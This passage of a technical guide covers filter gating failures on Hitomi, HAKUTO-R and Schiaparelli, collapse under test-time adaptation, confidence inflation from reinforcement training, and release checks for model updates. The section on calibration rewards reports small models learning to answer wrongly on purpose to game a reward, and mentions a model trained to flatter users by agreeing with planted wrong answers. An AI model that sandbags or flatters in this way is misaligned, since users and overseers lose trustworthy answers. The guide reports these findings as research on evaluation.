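| Steps since the jump | P (square metres) | Gate (± metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 100,100 | 1,583 |
| 3,598 | 359,900 | 3,000 |

The gate reopens after about 3,600 steps, or an hour at one reading per second. It takes so long because the gate's width depends on the square root of P. If P grew by only 1 per step, the wait would be more than four days. If the estimate also drifted away from the truth by 1 m per step, the gate would never reopen, because the error would always exceed the gate's width.

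Without a gate, the same filter would recover quickly, because at a gain of 0.5 each reading halves the error, bringing it below 3 m after ten readings. But if the altimeter had broken and the 3,000 m jump were false, the first bad reading would push a correct estimate 1,500 m off. A single innovation isn't enough to tell whether the sensor or the estimate is wrong, and the gate rejects the reading in both cases.

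That choice can make tracking less accurate even when the sensor works correctly. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) reports a simulation of a moving target tracked by a sensor that never failed. A gate designed to accept 95% of readings raised the average position error from about 3.3 to 5.4, give or take about 1.1 on the second figure.

*Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a gate can also reject an accurate reading because it arrives late, especially from a camera, whose images take time to process. If a craft is descending at 100 m/s, a reading that is one second old is off by 100 m, which puts it outside the 71 m gate.

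### How Hitomi was lost

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the Hitomi X-ray observatory in February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from partial telemetry and simulations, so parts of the sequence are estimates. All times are in Japan Standard Time.

The satellite calculated its attitude, the direction it was facing, from two instruments. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, but with a small offset, or bias, that would add up to a large error over time. A star tracker measured the attitude directly from the positions of stars. A Kalman filter combined the two measurements and also estimated the gyroscope bias.

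JAXA wanted to resume observing soon after each turn towards a new target, so it set the filter to restart with a high gain. The bias estimate would rise sharply and then settle as star-tracker readings arrived. At about 04:10 on 26 March the filter restarted and the estimate rose as usual, but the star tracker then lost its lock, probably because it had too few bright stars in view. With no readings to bring it down, the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, when the real bias was about 0.3.

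The satellite was holding still, but the software subtracted the false bias and calculated that the satellite was turning. The software then tried to stop this rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn the satellite by changing speed. This made the satellite turn at about 22 degrees an hour, while its calculated attitude stayed on target.

By 04:14 the star tracker was working again, but the software rejected its correct readings because they differed from the calculated attitude by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, an error that large builds up in under three minutes. JAXA had set the limit to filter out occasional star-tracker noise and expected people on the ground to handle anything more serious.

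A sun sensor could have exposed the error, but the software did not use it for this check. The sensor measured angles accurately only within 20 degrees, while normal observations could put the sun up to 30 degrees off. To avoid needless switches to safe mode, which would reduce observing time, JAXA checked the sun's direction against the calculated attitude, so the check relied on the estimate that had gone wrong.

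Overseas stations contacted the satellite at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, and the telemetry already showed low power at the first contact. But JAXA was using those stations to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry.

The wrong attitude also prevented the magnetic devices that normally slow the wheels from working properly. Soon after 10:00 the wheels neared their limit and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to find the sun. The thruster settings were wrong because, four weeks earlier, an operator at a support company had copied numbers from one software tool into another that required positive values, and had left the negative ones unchanged. The operator was doing the task for the first time without a manual, and nobody tested the new settings in the simulator.

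In safe mode, the thrusters therefore sped up the spin they were supposed to stop. The satellite had stayed intact through six hours of slow drift, but JAXA estimates that it broke up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after entering safe mode. JAXA calculated that the bench carrying one of the instruments would break off at about 125 degrees a second and the solar panels at 150.

### How HAKUTO-R missed the ground

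The lunar lander HAKUTO-R Mission 1, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on 26 April 2023. As it approached its landing site, it crossed a crater rim about 3 km high and its measured altitude rose sharply. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software attributed the mismatch between the measured and estimated altitudes to a faulty sensor and rejected the altimeter's measurements from then on. When the software estimated the altitude as zero, the lander was still about 5 km up.

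The lander kept descending at less than 1 m/s, as it would just before touchdown. At that speed, the remaining 5 km would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander ran out of fuel first and fell, hitting the surface at more than 100 m/s according to SpaceNews.

The altimeter, a laser rangefinder, had been working correctly. SpaceNews reports that its readings matched the altitude calculated from the lander's motion sensors until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater. Motion sensors can't detect a drop in the ground below, so both instruments may have been working properly when their readings began to differ. The 3 km rim explains only part of the 5 km error, and ispace does not account for the rest.

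The company had included the rejection rule to protect the lander from a failed sensor. It had moved the landing site after the main design review in February 2021. The original site, Lacus Somniorum, was a plain with few craters, and the later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The software had come from the American company Draper, but ispace took responsibility because it had set the requirements.

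Unlike JAXA, ispace does not say that the lander used a Kalman filter, or whether its rejection limit widened with time. The altitude example above illustrates the problem but is not a reconstruction of the lander's software.

### Testing whether the innovations are too large

An operator can check a filter's confidence without knowing the true position, because the filter predicts how large its innovations should be. The usual measure is the normalised innovation squared (NIS):

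$$\text{NIS} = \frac{(\text{reading} - \text{prediction})^2}{P + R}$$

If the model and variances are right and the errors follow a bell curve, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution whose average equals the number of measured quantities. According to *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization (2023)*, the filter is overconfident if the average of several NIS values is above the upper chi-square limit, and underconfident if it is below the lower one.

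For example, ten successive innovations from the altitude filter might be 12, −20, 25, −8, 30, 18, −26, 22, −15 and 28 m. Their squares add to 4,626. Dividing by P + R = 200, and then by 10, gives an average NIS of 2.31. A sound filter would give an average between 0.32 and 2.05 in 95% of such tests, so this one is probably overconfident. The gate would not have revealed this, because the largest innovation is only 30 m and all ten readings pass.

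The test must include the readings that the gate rejects. In the altitude example, the first reading after the jump has an NIS of 45,000. If the software calculates NIS only from accepted readings, that value never enters the average, which stays at its last healthy level.

Leaving out rejected readings also causes a subtler error in normal operation. In Or's calculation for two measured quantities and a gate that accepts 95% of readings, the accepted readings have an average NIS of 1.685 instead of 2. Software that adjusts R to bring the average back to 2 will make R too small, which tightens the gate and rejects more correct readings. In Or's simulation, this tuning cut R to about 80% of its true value and increased the share of correct readings rejected from 6% to 9%. Tuning R to bring the average to 1.685 instead kept it within about 4% of its true value.

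The bias is larger for trackers that choose among several radar returns. If two returns pass the gate and the tracker always picks the one nearer the prediction, the expected NIS is only 0.91. The filter then looks underconfident even if its variances are right.

On HAKUTO-R, an NIS test on all altimeter readings would probably have raised an alarm at the crater rim. On Hitomi, the test would have had no star-tracker readings while the tracker was unlocked. It could have raised an alarm when the tracker returned, but JAXA's report does not give the filter's variance then, so the size of the NIS value is unknown. In both cases the software had already detected a mismatch and responded by rejecting the sensor. An alarm would have helped only if it had triggered a different response, because nobody was monitoring Hitomi's telemetry and HAKUTO-R was running out of fuel.

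At 95% limits, a sound filter fails one test in twenty. A later section on alarms covers how to choose this false alarm rate. Passing the test doesn't prove that the estimated position is right. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization (2019)* describes a companion measure that compares the estimate's actual error with its stated variance, but it requires the true position, which engineers usually have only in simulation.

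### Raising the variance when readings disagree

The software can respond to a high NIS by enlarging P, which widens the gate and raises the gain. If the altitude filter doubles P after every rejected reading, the gate reopens after 12 rejections instead of about 3,600.

By then the gain is 0.9998, so the filter moves its estimate almost all the way to the next reading. That is correct if the ground has dropped away. But if the altimeter is stuck 3,000 m too high, the estimate moves just as close to the false altitude after the same 12 rejections, so variance inflation only delays the acceptance of a bad reading.

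Inflating the variance might have saved HAKUTO-R if its rejection limit depended on the variance. It would not have made Hitomi's filter accept measurements again, because the limit was fixed at 1 degree however uncertain the filter became. An engineer who plans to rely on variance inflation should check that the rejection limit depends on the filter's covariance, P.

### Limiting how long the software may reject a sensor

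After the loss of Hitomi, JAXA recommended that software should not reject a star tracker for long periods. On Hitomi, the rejection lasted almost six hours. A ten-minute limit would have ended it when the satellite was only about 5 degrees off target. JAXA's analysis suggests that giving the star tracker priority at that point would have corrected the bias and stopped the rotation. On HAKUTO-R, a time limit would have made the software accept a working altimeter again, but the lander would still have needed enough remaining fuel to land.

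The European test lander Schiaparelli, which crashed on Mars in October 2016, had a limit of this kind. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) describes how the opening of the parachute swung the lander so fast that its rotation sensor reached its maximum reading. The software kept adding up that maximum rate while the lander was swinging back and forth, so its estimate of the lander's orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong, almost upside down.

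The radar then began measuring the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted that distance to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's tilt, which is negative for tilts above 90 degrees. With a tilt of 165 degrees, a range of 4,000 m would become an altitude of about −3,900 m. After the radar had failed its consistency check for more than five seconds, the software accepted the radar measurements anyway, because the lander could not land without them.

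Because its altitude estimate was below ground level, the software released the parachute and shut off the thrusters after three seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at roughly 150 m/s. The consistency check had correctly detected a mismatch, but the fault was in the attitude estimate, which the software never checked. Nor did it check whether the altitude was physically possible. Readmitting a sensor is safer if the software first tests whether the combined result makes sense, and looks for another source of the mismatch if it doesn't.

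A person can also end the rejection. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a switch for each type of reading with three settings: apply the gate, reject every reading, or accept every reading. But someone must be able to use the switch in time. By late March JAXA was sending commands to Hitomi only from its station in Japan, and after the turn the satellite broke up before it next passed over that station.

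### Adding a third, independent sensor

With only two sources, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is wrong. A third source can show which one is wrong if it doesn't share their faults. JAXA's second recommendation was to check a satellite's attitude against direct measurements such as sun-sensor output or the power from the solar panels.

Either the power level or the sun sensor would probably have exposed Hitomi's error in time. Power was already low at 05:49, more than four hours before the thrusters fired. The sun sensor could detect the sun out to about 41 degrees. Because the satellite was turning at 21.7 degrees an hour, the sun should have left the sensor's view within about three and a half hours, even if it had started at the far side of its normal range. JAXA describes an alternative design in which a sun sensor with a wider view would have triggered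 a bias reset and a safe mode that used the wheels, so the faulty thruster settings would not have been used.

Hitomi had a second star tracker, but JAXA was using only one that day because it had not finished adjusting them. To keep the attitude steady during observations, even the planned two-tracker setup would have stopped using both whenever one was unavailable, so the second tracker would have been little help as a backup.

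A second altimeter on HAKUTO-R would have shown the same 3 km change as the first, which would have been strong evidence that the change was real. ispace (2025) traced the June 2025 crash of its next lander to the laser rangefinder hardware, which delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. Company officials said the software changes made after the first crash had worked, according to *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2 (2025)*. The second lander had more need of another altimeter than HAKUTO-R did, because better handling of rejected readings could not have produced the valid altitude that was missing.

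Adding sensors increases weight, cost and false alarms. JAXA left the sun sensor out of Hitomi's check because including it might have interrupted observations unnecessarily. After its second crash, ispace estimated that choosing new landing sensors and expanding its tests would add as much as 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million) to the cost of its next two missions.

### Resetting the filter without starting a new fault

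A reset is quicker than waiting for P to grow. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend different resets for different faults. If the estimate still seems sound but the filter is rejecting measurements because its variance is too small, the operator can reset the variance and keep the estimate. The operator can also reset the bias terms while keeping position and speed, or restart from an earlier saved state. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends keeping a separate backup orbit that no reading has altered since the filter started.

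On Hitomi, resetting the gyroscope bias, the obvious target, would have stopped the false rotation. But the attitude was already more than 1 degree wrong, so the software would still have had to start accepting star tracker measurements again. On HAKUTO-R, resetting the variance could have reopened the gate if the gate depended on it. Restarting from an altitude saved before the lander crossed the crater rim would not have helped, because that altitude would not have included the drop in the ground.

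The Hitomi accident also began with a filter reset. A large P after a reset gives the first few readings great influence, and if the readings then stop, the filter keeps the estimate those few produced. JAXA says that a lower gain would have kept the bias estimate from rising sharply, but the attitude would have taken longer to settle.

NASA recommends underweighting to moderate the gain. One simple form multiplies P by a number such as 1.2 in the denominator of the gain. With P = 10,000 and R = 100, this lowers the gain from 0.99 to 0.83. The variance after the update is then about 370 instead of 99, so the filter stays more responsive to later readings. However, it also uses good data more slowly, which matters during a landing.

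### Testing a true surprise as well as a broken sensor

Before deployment, engineers can simulate the same jump in a measurement twice, once as a sensor fault and once as a real change. In the altitude example, the first innovation is 3,000 m in both cases, so the software can't respond correctly to both using that reading alone. The test shows how long the software takes to tell the two cases apart, what other evidence it uses, and whether the craft can survive the delay.

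The simulation has to include the conditions in which the craft will operate. HAKUTO-R's simulations did not adequately cover its final route, and Schiaparelli's parachute model left out the sideways disturbances that occur as the parachute opens. Engineers should also simulate the fallback with the exact settings on board, and repeat the test whenever they change. On Hitomi, that test would have given the team a chance to find the wrong thruster settings before the satellite used them.

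## Keeping training, adaptation and updates from erasing uncertainty

A change to the model can make its confidence collapse even when the inputs stay the same. Some systems adjust their own parameters in use, developers train language models further on problems with checkable answers, and suppliers replace old versions with new ones. After each of these changes, the threshold that decides which outputs need human review is still the one set for the earlier model.

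### Adaptation that rewards certainty

Test-time adaptation means updating a model on the unlabelled data it meets in service, to help it cope with distribution shift. The best-known method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It minimises the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities $p_c$ are over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

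A prediction split 60/40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, a 90/10 split has 0.33, and a certain answer has zero. After each batch of inputs, Tent adjusts scales and shifts to lower the average entropy. These scales and shifts belong to the network's normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing between other layers, and make up less than 1% of the parameters.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions on damaged images were more often right, and because heavier damage raised entropy. On ImageNet-C, a standard collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, Tent cut the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a method that only re-estimated the normalisation statistics.

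But the objective doesn't use correct answers. For a single image, the quickest way to reach zero entropy is to put all the probability on whichever class already leads. Wang and colleagues noted this trivial solution and tried to prevent it by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch. However, entropy is also zero if the model gives every image in the batch the same answer with certainty. The original paper reported one failure, in which a model trained on handwritten digits adapted to photographs of house numbers and its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

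### How a small bias towards one class grows

Suppose a batch holds 50 images of class A and 50 of class B, but the classifier predicts A for 60 of them and B for 40. The two logits differ by 1 for every image, which gives each prediction a confidence of 73%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that adaptation changes only one number, which is added to A's logit for every image.

For an image with gap g and probability p of being A, raising the gap lowers the entropy at a rate of g × p × (1 − p). Images that lean towards A therefore pull the shift up, and those that lean towards B pull it down.

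| Shift so far | Gap, 60 images leaning to A | Gap, 40 images leaning to B | Net pull towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 12.6 |

The pull more than triples by the time the shift reaches 1. The 40 images are then at 50/50, and any further shift gets them all classified as A, leaving nothing to pull the other way. Real adaptation often helps because it changes thousands of scales and shifts at once and can also move the classes apart.

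Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove two related propositions about image-text models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of each class name. Their first proposition covers the moment before adaptation. Damage to images squeezes their embeddings together. Suppose all of them lie within a distance ε of one shared direction, and one of the K class names leads the others along that direction by at least ρ, where ρ is more than 2ε. The average probability of the leading class is then at least

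$$1 - (K-1)\,e^{-(\rho - 2\varepsilon)/\tau}$$

where τ is a small constant by which the model divides its similarity scores. With 10 classes, τ = 0.01 and a lead of 0.07, embeddings within 0.02 of the shared direction guarantee that class 55% of the probability, and embeddings within 0.01 guarantee it 94%.

The second proposition, on the adaptation itself, is that if the model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-L}$, where L is the batch's average entropy. This minimum is about 61% at an entropy of 0.5, 90% at 0.1 and 99% at 0.01, so minimising entropy in this case forces the model towards a single answer.

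The propositions' conditions are much more extreme than those ordinary image damage produces. Under heavy noise, Kang and Guo measured an average similarity of 0.92 between image embeddings, up from 0.79 on clean images. Because the embeddings are unit vectors, a typical one is then about 0.29 from the shared direction, so the first proposition would need a lead of more than 0.57, far larger than CLIP normally produces. The propositions are better read as describing the end state, and how a model gets there from a modest bias has to be found by experiment.

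Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, compared two classifiers' predictions before and after adaptation. They trained the first to find tumours in tissue slides from one hospital and adapted it to slides from others. The second sorted photographs into 1,000 classes.

| New data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
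| Slides, hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Slides, hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs in heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, adaptation corrected a mild bias. At hospital 5, the bias was worse to begin with, and the adapted classifier missed every tumour. Nielen and colleagues explain that the shift had already pushed more than half of the tumour slides across the decision boundary, and entropy minimisation tightened the mixed cluster instead of splitting it. The second classifier probably mistakes fog for steam.

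### Recognising the collapse while it happens

During this kind of collapse, entropy falls while predictions concentrate in a few classes. Falling entropy alone looks like success because the method is designed to lower it, and a confidence threshold makes things worse because nearly every case passes. The operator therefore has to plot the share of the most-predicted class alongside the average entropy.

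Kang and Guo count a run as collapsed when more than half of the predictions are for one class. Tent collapsed on at least one kind of damage for six of the seven image-text models they tested. In those runs, the top class accounted for between 61% and 96% of predictions on average, depending on the model, though only 10% of the images belonged to it. For the standard CLIP model, accuracy in the collapsed runs fell from 43.7% without adaptation to 23.1% with it.

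An overall average can hide this. Across all 15 kinds of damage, Tent raised the same model's accuracy from 61.2% to 62.0%, even though accuracy rose eight points on weather effects and fell 21 on noise.

A camera may really see nothing but trucks for an hour, so a high top-class share doesn't prove collapse. The operator needs to compare the predictions with the normal mix of cases or with those of an unadapted copy of the model. The size of the parameter updates is another clue. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the updates jumped in size as a model began to collapse and then shrank almost to zero, since a model that is certain of everything has no entropy left to remove.

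### Resetting the model or changing what it minimises

Niu and colleagues built a method called SAR with three safeguards. It skips images whose entropy is high, favours parameter settings where small changes matter little, and resets the model when it appears to have collapsed. For the reset, SAR keeps a running average of entropy:

$$e_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,e_{\text{old}} + 0.1 \times \text{latest entropy}$$

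SAR restores the original parameters if its running average of entropy drops below 0.2. If that average were 2.0 and entropy suddenly fell to zero, the reset would happen after 22 updates.

Niu and colleagues measured what the reset added to the other two safeguards, using images sorted by class. On a vision transformer, it raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2%. The whole gain came from two kinds of image corruption, snow (19.7% to 49.1%) and frost (22.1% to 48.3%). On a convolutional network, the reset added nothing. Under elastic distortion, that network's accuracy was 9.2% with or without the reset, about half the 18.7% it had without adaptation. The identical scores suggest that the entropy average never fell below 0.2, and so that adaptation can seriously degrade a model without triggering the reset.

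The limit of 0.2 also suits a task with 1,000 classes, where entropy can be as high as 6.9. With two classes the maximum is 0.69, and a well-calibrated 95/5 prediction has an entropy of about 0.2. A two-class system that is working properly could reset itself repeatedly, so the limit needs to reflect each model's normal entropy.

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective instead. It inserts one small linear layer just before the classifier and computes two outputs from the same features, one through the new layer and one bypassing it. The method minimises the entropy of the first output plus a penalty for differing from the second, which it treats as fixed during the update. The small layer easily learns a shortcut such as "always answer A", so the shortcut soon produces a difference between the outputs, which the penalty discourages.

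With images in class order, ZeroSiam averaged 52.9% accuracy over five models, compared with 38.8% for SAR, 30.9% for Tent and 29.0% without adaptation. In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues adapted the models only on images the models had initially misclassified. ZeroSiam still reached 52.0%, while Tent fell to 21.7%. ZeroSiam also took no longer to run than Tent.

This design does not rule out the collapsed solution, although Chen and colleagues say it does. If both outputs gave the same certain answer for every input, the entropy and the penalty would both be zero, which is the lowest possible score. The protection has to come from the path the updates take, and the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

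Nielen and colleagues use a simpler correction, weighting each image's entropy by the inverse of how often the model predicts its class. At hospital 5, where 85% of predictions were "normal", a normal prediction would get a weight of 0.59 and a tumour prediction 3.33. Over all pairs of hospitals, average accuracy for one type of network was 96.5%, compared with 87.9% for Tent and 87.4% with no adaptation. The method works less well when one class really does dominate the data for a while. On photographs sorted by class, a vision transformer reached 42.2% accuracy with the default setting, compared with 53.0% for Tent.

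CAMA pulls the average prediction towards an estimate of the true class mix, taken from the first few batches. Kang and Guo report no collapse with it on any of the seven models. CAMA needs those early batches to be representative, and it needs a memory of past images when classes arrive in long runs.

All of these gains are in accuracy. A method that lowers entropy raises confidence on wrong answers as well as right ones, so a system that uses confidence to decide when to ask a person could become more accurate and still make more unreviewed errors. I would leave adaptation off in such a system unless labelled tests show that it also reduces the number of errors above the confidence threshold. If adaptation is on, a frozen copy of the original model should run alongside the adapted one, at least on a sample of cases. Storing the copy takes almost no extra space because so few parameters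 differ.

### Why rewarding only correct answers raises confidence

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at maths and programming, training them on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several responses to each question. The program scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

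That reward does not keep the probability spread out. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.3, a second correct solution 0.2, and wrong responses 0.5 in total. The average reward is 0.5. A basic training step changes each response's logit by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The first solution's logit rises by 0.15 and the second's by 0.10, so the first becomes even more likely relative to the second, though both are correct. Over many steps, the model tends to settle on one way of answering. As it does, confidence calculated from the probability of the response rises, including on new questions that the model gets wrong.

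In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that the optimal policy always puts all its probability on a single correct response, but their argument doesn't support a claim that strong. A policy that splits its probability between two correct responses earns the same full reward, so the single response is only one of many optima. The result is still useful because it shows that the reward gives the model no reason to avoid putting all its probability on one correct response.

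In an experiment presented at the machine learning conference ICML, researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B on maths problems for about 120 steps, with eight responses per question. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.03). A confidence threshold of 0.90 would have stopped roughly half of the answers before training and hardly any afterwards, when only 42.5% of the answers were right.

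Ma and colleagues also track overconfidence error, a version of the expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during training, while ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. ECE fell mostly because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, which closed part of the gap between accuracy and confidence. A team that tracked only ECE would have concluded that calibration was improving.

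By the paper's formula, overconfidence error is one part of ECE and can't exceed it, yet the reported overconfidence error is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. The 0.362 may be an average over only the overconfident answers. Overconfidence error probably did rise, but the size of the rise can't be compared with an ECE.

Discrimination also got worse. The AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for probability-based confidence, and from 0.61 to 0.53, little better than chance, for confidence expressed in words.

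### Rewarding calibration jointly or separately

The obvious fix is a joint reward, which combines the reward for a correct answer with a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. Training then optimizes the whole response for the sum. RLCR, the best-known version, subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not).

Ma and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict whenever the model is overconfident. The model can lower its average confidence by giving confident responses less often, but those responses are also more likely to be right, so it loses some correct answers.

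Their own method, DCPO, separates training for correctness from training for calibration. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness updates only the words of the answer, and the reward for calibration updates only the words of the confidence. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the share of the group's responses that were right and the score for this response, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If six of eight responses are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group share steadies the training because it is less noisy than a single response's score.

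| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, five benchmarks | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, confidence from probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Joint reward (RLCR), stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards (DCPO), stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 |

When Ma and colleagues merged DCPO's two updates and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This is good evidence that separating the updates helps in their set-up.

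### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues say that joint rewards noticeably reduce accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the comparison. RLCR scores 3.9 points below the first row of the table and only 0.9 below the second, where the model also has to state its confidence. The most striking loss is on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 32.8%. That test has just 30 questions, so the loss is about two questions.

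*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* is more favourable to joint rewards, and one of the rewards it tests is the RLCR formula. The paper examines when a model could get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. If a model has probability p of answering correctly and states p as its confidence, its expected reward under RLCR is p². A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so trying to answer correctly gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above 0.

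Doubling the calibration penalty changes the expected reward to 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting that it is wrong.

Small models did learn to do this. With the doubled penalty, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a set of hard maths problems fell below 0.1%, compared with around 40% to 50% after training on correctness alone. On reading questions with some of the source texts missing, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones, so the model mostly gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. Training on calibration alone brought accuracy to almost zero on every dataset, because a model that always answers "Unknown" with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

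With the RLCR formula, the same model scored within about two points of correctness-only training on every dataset. Most of the other rewards that passed the paper's test did about as well. But with a hybrid of the squared and logarithmic penalties, which also passed, the model's score on the easier maths problems fell from 53% to 33%, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

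The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. A sound joint reward seems to reduce accuracy by a few points at most, but a badly weighted one can eliminate nearly all of it. Separate rewards look like the better choice where accuracy matters most, but the evidence for them comes from one team and one base model.

### Catching flat confidence during training

Calibration training can also go wrong without reducing accuracy. For example, the average confidence of the small Qwen model described earlier stayed near 0.1, probably because the model misread the scale. A model that is failing on purpose could show the same average confidence, but its accuracy would fall, whereas the Qwen model's accuracy rose.

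For the first fault, the developer can state the scale more clearly, or reject a run early if right answers keep getting low numbers. For the second, the developer has to change the reward. In both cases, the developer should save separate histograms of confidence for right and wrong answers at every checkpoint, and stop the run when the two merge, because waiting for the final evaluation would waste the rest of the run.

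Rewarding a model for pleasing the user may also harm calibration, but the evidence so far is weak. Sahoo's experiment, mentioned earlier, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. After 750 training steps, ECE had not changed by a statistically significant amount, even when the reward included a bonus for certain-sounding words.

The training may have been too weak to test the idea. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo expects that longer training would have a larger effect. The experiment neither shows that flattery ruins calibration nor rules it out. A correction fitted to 200 labelled questions reduced the flattering model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 on the remaining 800, a far larger change than the training had caused. Refitting the correction after any further training takes little effort and is probably worthwhile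 even when the training looks harmless.

### Replacing the model behind a fixed threshold

A threshold of 0.90 is meaningful only for the model that produces the scores. The same threshold would give quite different results for Qwen3-8B before and after its maths training. A new prompt, a different way of asking for the confidence, or compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware can also change the results. Suppliers of hosted models sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the operator may not know that an update has happened.

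An update can erase uncertainty even when it improves accuracy. Suppose a company runs an old and a new version on the same 1,000 labelled cases. If they had to answer every case, the old version would get 800 right and the new one 860. The table shows how each version would handle the cases with the confidence threshold set at 0.90.

| | New: acts, right | New: acts, wrong | New: asks a person | Total |
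|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: acts, right | 550 | 12 | 8 | 570 |
| Old: acts, wrong | 14 | 15 | 1 | 30 |
| Old: asks a person | 246 | 63 | 91 | 400 |
| Total | 810 | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |

Unreviewed errors triple, from 30 to 90. Of those 90, 63 are in cases that staff used to review. Accuracy and ECE would not reveal this, because neither depends on the threshold.

Comparing the versions case by case also needs few cases to give a clear result. The update introduces 75 unreviewed errors and removes 15, an imbalance that would almost never arise by chance. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the company should also run the old version twice. If those two runs disagree on 40 outcomes, a similar number of changes in the new version is weak evidence that the update had any effect.

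### A release procedure

1. Keep a fixed set of labelled cases that nobody uses for training. It should include cases the system passed to people, since those are the ones a more confident version will start deciding. Add some damaged inputs from the severity test, because two versions can agree on clean data and differ badly on the rest.
2. Record everything that affects the score: the model version, prompt, preprocessing, sampling settings and any correction applied to the confidence. For a hosted model, request a dated version if the supplier offers one, and rerun the labelled set on a schedule in case something changes anyway.
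3. Run both versions on the set and fill in the table above. Read through the cases in which the old version was right or asked a person and the new one acts wrongly. If they share a customer group, a language or a type of fault, the total understates the problem.
4. Refit the correction and the threshold for the new version. Say the company tolerates errors in 5% of the cases the system decides, a figure that a later section explains how to choose. In the example, a threshold of 0.97 might leave 700 cases with 33 errors, or 4.7%. The system would still decide more cases than the 600 it decided before.
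5. Check the new threshold on labelled cases that played no part in choosing it. Even 33 errors in 700 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3.4% to 6.5%, so a company that can't accept 6% needs more cases or a stricter threshold.
6. Run the new version on live cases without letting it act. This needs no labels, and it shows how many cases staff will receive and whether the scores have bunched up near the threshold.
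7. Move a small share of the cases over first, and decide beforehand what result would send them back.

Refitting works only while the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. If they no longer do, the company needs to either use another source of confidence, such as agreement between repeated answers, or keep the old version.

The company should store the old model, threshold, prompt and correction as one package and restore them together if it has to roll back an update. Running the old model with the new threshold of 0.97, or the new model with the old threshold of 0.90, would create a combination that nobody has tested. The company should rehearse the rollback before the release, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old version by the time it is needed. The only safe option may then be to send every case to a person, and the company should know in advance whether it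 has the staff for that.

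## Checking whether a coverage guarantee still holds

An error rate measured on labelled cases, as in the release procedure above, is only an estimate. Split conformal prediction has a proven coverage guarantee, but it holds only on average and only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Most of the prediction sets for one group of people can therefore omit the correct answer even while the guarantee holds. If the conditions of use change, the guarantee can also stop holding without any visible sign.

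### What a 90% average leaves open

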